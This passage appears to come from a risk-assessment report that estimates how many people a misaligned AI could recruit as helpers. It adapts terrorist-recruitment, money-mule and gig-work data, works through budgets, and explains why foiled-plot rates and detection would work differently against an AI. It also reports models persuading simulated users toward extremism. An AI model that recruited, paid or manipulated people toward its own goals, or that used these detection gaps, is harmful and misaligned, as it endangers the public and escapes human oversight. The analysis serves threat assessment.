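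Commercial models might refuse to help, but not reliably. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, asked leading models to argue for 600 claims and actions, some harmless and some criminal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join Islamic State. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still made an attempt in about 30 percent of the worst cases. After the researchers told Google, a newer version of Gemini complied much less often. The test counted attempts to persuade another AI playing the listener, so it doesn't show whether any human would have been convinced.

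If extremist groups do adopt such agents, the figure of 39 per million will describe recruitment as it was before they did. A rate measured afterwards would be a much better guide to how many people an AI could recruit, because an AI would have done the talking. But that rate would already include the effect of unlimited conversation, so an assessor who used it would have to leave out the correction for scale to avoid counting the same advantage twice.

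Measures against extremist agents would also affect a misaligned AI. Yeo proposes a legal ban on AI agents making first contact with people, and wants platforms to tie each account to a real human. Rules like these would make it harder for an AI to approach people who hadn't come to it first, and it would have to reach those people to do much better than Islamic State's recruiters did. It could still talk to people who came to it, such as the users of a popular chatbot.

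## Combining the corrections into an estimate

The corrections produce a rate for each kind of helper. To turn a rate into a number of people who have done something useful for an AI, an assessor also needs to know how many people the AI reaches and what share of those who agree to help follow through.

### The product

For any kind of helper,

H = N × a × g × f

where H is the number of people who finish the task, N is the number the AI reaches, a is the share of those people who answer, g is the share of those answering who agree to help, and f is the share of those agreeing who finish. The last input is one minus the loss rate.

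We can estimate each term separately only for sympathetic helpers. About 0.5 to 2 percent of the people campaigns text have a proper exchange with the AI, which gives a. In the petition experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 13 to 20 percentage points, which gives g. Signing completes the task, so f is 1. For committed recruits, we know roughly how many people saw Islamic State's videos and how many reached Syria or Iraq, but not how many answered a recruiter in between, so we have to use one number for the whole process.

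| Kind of helper | Starting rate | Whom it counts | Losses still to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed recruit | 39 per million, from Islamic State | People who arrived | Those who quit or get caught after joining |
| Sympathetic helper | 0.5–2% who answer × 13–20% who agree | People who signed a petition | None |
| Paid helper, legal errand | 9% who do gig work × 5.3–9% who apply | People who offered to do a job | All of them, including people who never turn up |
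| Unwitting or half-suspecting helper | 690 per million a year, from British money mules | People whose banks noticed them | Those caught before they did anything useful |

Some of these inputs, such as the count of travellers and the applications on RentAHuman, are measurements, but others are judgements. The rate transfers only if an AI's audience contains as many predisposed people as Islamic State's did, and nobody has measured whether it does. Nor has anybody measured whether gig workers in general respond to offers as RentAHuman's visitors do. The factor of one to three for unlimited conversation is also a judgement, based mainly on France.

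The number of people reached in every row is a judgement, and reaching them may cost money. In the study that advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, the total cost was two or three cents per person who saw the advertisement. Reaching ten million people that way would cost about $230,000 to $330,000. An AI that already runs a popular chatbot would pay almost nothing to reach people through it.

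### Losses that the rates already include

The count of 4,900 Western adults excludes Islamic State recruits who never reached Syria because the police arrested them at the airport, a platform deleted the account they were talking to, or their parents reported them. The rate of 39 per million therefore already accounts for these losses. Many people were stopped in these ways. For example, the authorities had prevented 12 percent of the attackers and plotters whom Hamid and Ariza studied from going abroad to fight. Multiplying 39 by the share of extremists who escape the police would subtract the same arrests twice.

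Figures based on arrests have the opposite problem. They include only people who got caught, such as Israelis charged with spying for Iran and British money mules reported by banks, so subtracting the share who get caught would leave nobody. The estimate should instead count those who did what the recruiter wanted before they were caught, and add the people who escaped notice.

Applications for errands are counted before any losses, so the full loss rate must be subtracted from them. But the bottom of the earlier range for errands, 2,400 per million, already excludes the half of applicants assumed to be fake or never to do the job. An assessor who starts from 2,400 shouldn't subtract no-shows a second time.

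### How many plots fail

The best-documented losses after recruitment are plots that the authorities or the public stopped. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Of these, 82 percent were at least partly stopped, and only 15 plots succeeded completely.

The share is lower in Europe. In *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, Nesser (2024) found that counting only the attacks that jihadists launched in Western Europe would miss 58 percent of the activity. He gives figures for individual countries in a University of Oslo talk, *Foiled plots*.

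| Where | Share of jihadist plots stopped |
|---|---|
| Jordan (University of Oslo) | Nearly 85% |
| United States (START) | 82%, wholly or partly |
| Britain (University of Oslo) | 74% |
| Eight Western countries, 2014–2020 (Hamid and Ariza) | 62% |
| Western Europe (Nesser) | 58% |
| France (University of Oslo) | 41% |

The figures vary partly because researchers count different things as plots. Nesser looks for evidence of a jihadist motive, a target and physical preparation. START includes 14 plots in which someone only communicated an intention. It also includes sting operations, in which an undercover officer supplied a fake bomb and waited for the suspect to set it off. Some of those suspects might never have got that far alone, so the American figure probably overstates how often the authorities stop a plot that would have worked. But intelligence services keep some successes secret,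 which makes all the figures too low.

The number of people involved strongly affects whether a plot is detected or completed. A Norwegian study cited by Nesser found that single attackers went undetected in 57 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for groups. Among the people Hamid and Ariza classed as radicalised mostly online, 18 percent of those who acted alone completed an attack, compared with 5 percent of those who acted in a group. An AI's helpers may never meet, which makes them resemble single attackers. But they would all be in touch with the same recruiter, and START found that only 14 percent of plots involved people who acted without outside guidance.

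These shares are too pessimistic for most of what an AI would want done. Terrorism is probably the crime that Western governments work hardest to prevent, and they don't assign surveillance teams to ordinary tasks like delivering parcels. The shares are a reasonable guide only for a committed recruit whose task is a serious and closely watched crime.

Recruiters do not always lose a person whom the authorities stop once. ICCT reports that the man who attacked Berlin Pride in July 2026, killing one person and injuring 29, had tried to join Islamic State's Sahel branch fourteen months earlier. Officials had stopped him at the airport in Nouakchott, Mauritania's capital, so a count of travellers would have recorded him as a loss to the recruiter.

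### How often attackers tell someone first

Plots are often discovered because the plotter talks about them. Threat assessors call this leakage, and estimates of the share of attackers who do it range from about a third to nearly all.

*The Challenge of Detecting Ideologically Unattached Terrorists* (McBride and Hagy, 2024) covers 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. About 32 percent had given a warning, made a threat or announcement, or used social media in connection with the attack. The share rises to 60 percent under a broad definition that adds extremist symbols and a strong interest in firearms, mass violence or other extremists. *Killing All Infidels* (Tampe and Bondü, 2025) uses prosecution files on 27 Islamist attacks in Germany. Of the 48 offenders, 96 percent had given some sign, over about a year on average. Its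 definition is also broad, and the signs rarely included details of the plan.

The lower figure is closest to the everyday meaning of telling someone, although it includes people who only posted during the attack. But the American data cover only people who went through with an attack, so they omit anyone who was arrested because they talked. The share who talked must therefore be higher among everyone who planned an attack.

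Nearly all of the German offenders gave signs and still attacked. A recruit who gives signs is lost only if somebody recognises and reports them. In Maryland in 2024, for example, a teenager told a fellow hospital patient about a document describing his plan for school shootings, and the patient went to the police. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) uses the case to argue for training the people who are likely to hear such things. In START's data, tips from the community or the family set off the investigation in 16 plots, about one in six of the foiled plots. Surveillance and informants accounted for about two thirds.

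The kind of person an AI recruits would affect how many talk. Of the 24 attackers who had a motive other than ideology, such as money or revenge, six (25 percent) gave a warning in the narrow sense, compared with 37 percent of those with an ideology. This suggests that paid helpers are more discreet, but two more warnings would have nearly closed the gap. Hagy found that attackers who wanted fame were about three times as likely as others to give such a warning. If an AI attracts people by telling them they are important, it may get more recruits but also lose more of them because they talk.

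### How an AI's losses could differ

When police arrest an extremist recruiter, everyone that recruiter was talking to loses their contact. Nobody can arrest an AI, and if it loses one helper, it can keep talking to the rest. The extremist rate already reflects the recruits lost through such arrests, so in this respect it is slightly too low for an AI, though there is no good evidence on how much.

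Police also stopped most of the American plots by watching or infiltrating circles they already regarded as dangerous. They have no comparable list of people who might help an AI, so an AI's first recruits would probably attract less attention than jihadist recruits do. Some might also feel less need to tell a friend because they could confide in the AI, as Jaswant Singh Chail did with his chatbot.

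However, an AI has weaknesses that a movement lacks. It needs computers to run on, a way to pay people and somewhere to find them, and a few companies supply most of each. The site RentAHuman, for example, could have removed about half of the listings that came through software channels by closing five accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar traced the 99 listings to 28 accounts, and the five busiest had posted 49 of them.

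Losses that arrive together are much worse for a plan than the same losses spread out. As an invented example, suppose an AI has 4,000 people doing one errand each and needs 3,000 errands done. If each person has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, independently of the others, about 3,600 finish and the plan is practically certain to have enough. Now suppose nobody drops out, but there is a one in five chance that a payment company closes the AI's account when half of the errands are done. The average loss is still 10 percent, but the plan now fails one time in five. The input f measures only the average, so it is the same in both cases and doesn't reflect the higher risk of failure in the second.

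When an AI's approaches to recruits are similar, finding one also makes it easier to find others. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles and wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with only one false alarm. The rules would do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after reading these ones. But if simple rules can catch a sixth of a site's listings, an investigator with one confirmed example of an AI's approach could probably find many of the others. This would probably be harder with a movement that has dozens of human recruiters, because their styles differ.

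It is hard to tell whether these differences raise or lower the AI's average losses, but they make its results less predictable, with few losses for a while and then possibly many in one day.

### Ten million people, worked through

Suppose an AI reaches ten million adults and has $100,000 to spend on helpers (both numbers are invented). It pays $25, the median price on RentAHuman, for each completed task.

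At the uncorrected Islamic State rate, an AI would get 390 committed recruits. If it recruited for its own cause, the lack of a shared identity and face-to-face contact would reduce this by a factor of 8 to 80, and unlimited conversation would increase it by a factor of one to three. The middle case below uses 25 and 1.7, roughly the geometric means of those ranges.

- Low: 390 ÷ 80 × 1 ≈ 5
- Middle: 390 ÷ 25 × 1.7 ≈ 27
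- High: 390 ÷ 8 × 3 ≈ 146

These people join in the sense that Islamic State's recruits did when they arrived in Syria. If the task then takes a year, some will quit or get caught. This estimate assumes that half last, which is an invented share. Of the 41,490 foreigners Cook and Vale counted, 7,366 (18 percent) had gone home by June 2018, though many others had died or were in prison. Most people who joined the Unification Church after its London workshops left within two years. Half is therefore plausible, and it leaves 2, 13 or 73 people.

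For paid helpers, the calculation starts from the labour market. The shares who finish (50, 70 and 90 percent) are invented.

- Low: 10,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.053 × 0.5 ≈ 24,000
- Middle: 10,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.07 × 0.7 ≈ 44,000
- High: 10,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.9 ≈ 73,000

But $100,000 pays for only 4,000 tasks at $25 each, so the estimate is 4,000 in all three cases. If the AI paid in advance, it would lose the money it gave to people who never finished, so only 2,800 tasks would get done in the middle case.

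For unwitting helpers whose task has some warning signs, the money mule rate gives 6,900 people in a year. The estimate assumes that half of them do something useful before a bank or the police intervene. The low case also assumes that half of the mules knew what they were doing and so don't count as unwitting. The high case assumes that only one British adult in five ever received an offer, which would make the rate among people reached five times as high. All three shares are invented.

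- Low: 10,000,000 × 0.00069 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1,700
- Middle: 10,000,000 × 0.00069 × 0.5 ≈ 3,500
- High: 10,000,000 × 0.00069 × 5 × 0.5 ≈ 17,000

If these people also want $25 each, their pay has to come out of the same $100,000. The high case falls to 4,000 people, and an AI that hired the 3,500 people in the middle case could pay for only about 500 ordinary errands with the rest.

Sympathetic helpers depend on the cause. For an AI's own cause, the earlier rate of 25 to 150 per million gives 250 to 1,500 people. For a popular cause, a middle estimate takes 1 percent who have a conversation and a rise of 16 percentage points in the share who agree. It then keeps 14 percent of that effect, the same allowance as before for the difference between a paid study and real life:

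10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.16 × 0.14 ≈ 2,200

If 2 percent have a conversation and the whole of the largest effect carries over, the number is about 39,000.

| Kind of helper | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause, joins | 5 | 27 | 146 |
| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause, lasts a year | 2 | 13 | 73 |
| Sympathetic helper, one small favour | 250 (AI's own cause) | 2,200 (popular cause) | 39,000 (popular cause) |
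| Paid helper, legal errand | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Unwitting helper, task with warning signs | 1,700 | 3,500 | 4,000 |

The paid and unwitting rows shouldn't be added together, because each assumes that the AI spends nothing on the other. The rows also cover different periods, from a single offer for errands to about five years for committed recruits. An AI that needed committed recruits within a few months would therefore get fewer than the table shows.

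### Which inputs matter most

The middle estimate is 13 committed recruits who last a year. Changing one input at a time, while holding the others at their middle values, shows where better evidence would help.

| Input | Range | Committed recruits who last a year |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million to 100 million (invented) | 1 to 130 |
| Starting rate | 8 to 160 per million | 3 to 54 |
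| Identity and face-to-face contact | Divide by 80 to divide by 8 | 4 to 41 |
| Share who last a year | 25% to 90% (invented) | 7 to 24 |
| Unlimited conversation | Multiply by 1 to multiply by 3 | 8 to 23 |

The number of people reached has the largest effect on the estimate, partly because its range is so wide. The number recruited probably grows less than proportionally with it, because an AI that has already talked to the most receptive million people will do worse with the next million.

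The starting rate comes second, and an assessor can narrow its range by defining "reached". The range runs from the rate among all Western adults to the rate among people who watched a whole beheading video. If the AI sends a message to everyone in a country, 8 per million is the safer starting point. If N counts only people who sought out the AI's material and paid attention to all of it, 160 per million may be fair, but N will then be far smaller than ten million. Combining the largest audience with the highest rate would use two incompatible definitions of exposure.

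Lowering the share of recruits who last to 25 percent would only halve the estimate, so this share matters less than the attention terrorism researchers pay to foiled plots might suggest.

The number of paid helpers depends on different inputs, mainly the AI's budget and the price of each errand. If the AI reached one million people instead of ten million, about 4,400 would still be willing to do the errand and finish it, which is more than the 4,000 it could afford. Doubling the share who apply wouldn't increase the number of errands it could buy either. But a budget of $10,000 would buy 400 errands and a budget of $1 million would buy 40,000, while a price of $100 instead of $25 would cut the number from 4,000 to 1,000. An assessor who wants to know how many errands an AI could buy should spend less time on acceptance rates and more on how much money the AI could get.

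### How many helpers different tasks need

None of these numbers is large or small except in relation to a task.

| What the AI wants | Helpers needed | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Errands for one plan | 200 (invented) | It can pay for 20 times as many |
| Property held in loyal hands for a year | 5 (invented) | Enough in the middle case, too few in the low one |
| A violent act by one or two people | 1 or 2 | Enough people join even in the low case |
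| Access to a particular server room | One of six engineers | Almost none, through mass recruitment |
| A mass movement | 1 million (invented) | Far too few in every case |

The violent act is the most worrying row because it may need only one person, so even a rate of one recruit in two million people is a concern. In START's data, two thirds of the plots involved one person and another sixth involved two, so five recruits would be enough for most plots of that kind. If each of the five acted alone and the authorities had an 82 percent chance of stopping each one, as in the United States, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63 percent. This calculation treats the five as independent, but the chance would be lower if a single discovery might expose them all. It could also be higher, since the 82 percent includes plots that police stopped only in part.

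By contrast, a recruitment rate can't predict whether an AI could recruit the six engineers, because the AI would approach them individually. If they were all among the ten million and were as likely to join as anyone else, the expected number of recruits among them would be 6 × 2.7 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1/60,000.

Even the best case for sympathetic helpers is 39,000 people who each do one small favour, which is far short of the broad public support that some writers think an AI would need before acting openly. To build a movement, an AI would have to reach billions of people or find a cause that spreads without its help.

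### Mistakes that change the answer

Double counting usually makes an estimate too low. An assessor can detect it by applying the calculation to Islamic State itself, without the corrections specific to an AI, and comparing the result with the number of people who actually joined. For example, multiplying a rate of 39 per million by 18 percent, the share of American plots that nobody stopped, gives 7 per million. With an audience of 126 million, that predicts about 880 Western recruits. The actual number was 4,900, so the assessor has subtracted something twice. The prediction will instead be too high if the assessor raises the rate to account for personal conversation when the starting figure already depends on it.

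Multiplying related factors as if they were independent is a harder mistake to spot. The factor of 80 for committed recruits combines a 16-fold reduction for the lack of a shared identity with a fivefold reduction for the lack of face-to-face contact. The fivefold figure assumes that a fifth of recruits came through the internet alone. If the share among converts was half, removing face-to-face contact would only halve the number of converts, and the combined factor would be 32. This mistake is a risk when the product describes a group nobody has observed, in this case converts whom Islamic State recruited entirely online. A direct count of that group would be better than multiplying the two reductions.

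Relationships between the inputs also affect the width of the range. If four inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the combined uncertainty is roughly a factor of nine. If all the errors go the same way, it is a factor of 81. Some of an AI's inputs are probably related, since an AI that is unusually good at conversation would also be better at making up for the lack of face-to-face contact. A narrow range around an estimate that multiplies many guesses is therefore suspect.

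Rates from volunteers cause errors because they are often the only precise numbers available. If 9 percent of any ten million people applied for an errand on RentAHuman, there would be 900,000 applicants, but the site had only about 787,000 registered profiles worldwide in early December 2026. When an estimate exceeds the entire known pool, the assessor has probably applied a rate from people who came looking to people who didn't. The assessor can correct this by multiplying the rate by the share of the population who resemble the volunteers, as the estimate here does with the 9 percent for gig work.

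Finally, people tend to mistake a small rate for a small number of people. Cook and Vale's 41,490 foreigners were fewer than six of every million people in the world. They joined a group that, at its peak in late 2014, held more than 100,000 square kilometres of land with 11 million residents, according to a graphic in The Straits Times (2019). Syrians and Iraqis did much of the fighting, so the foreigners were not solely responsible for those gains, but anyone who had dismissed six in a million as negligible would have been unprepared for them. This mistake is easy to recognise because the estimate gives only a rate, without the number of people or what they would need to do.
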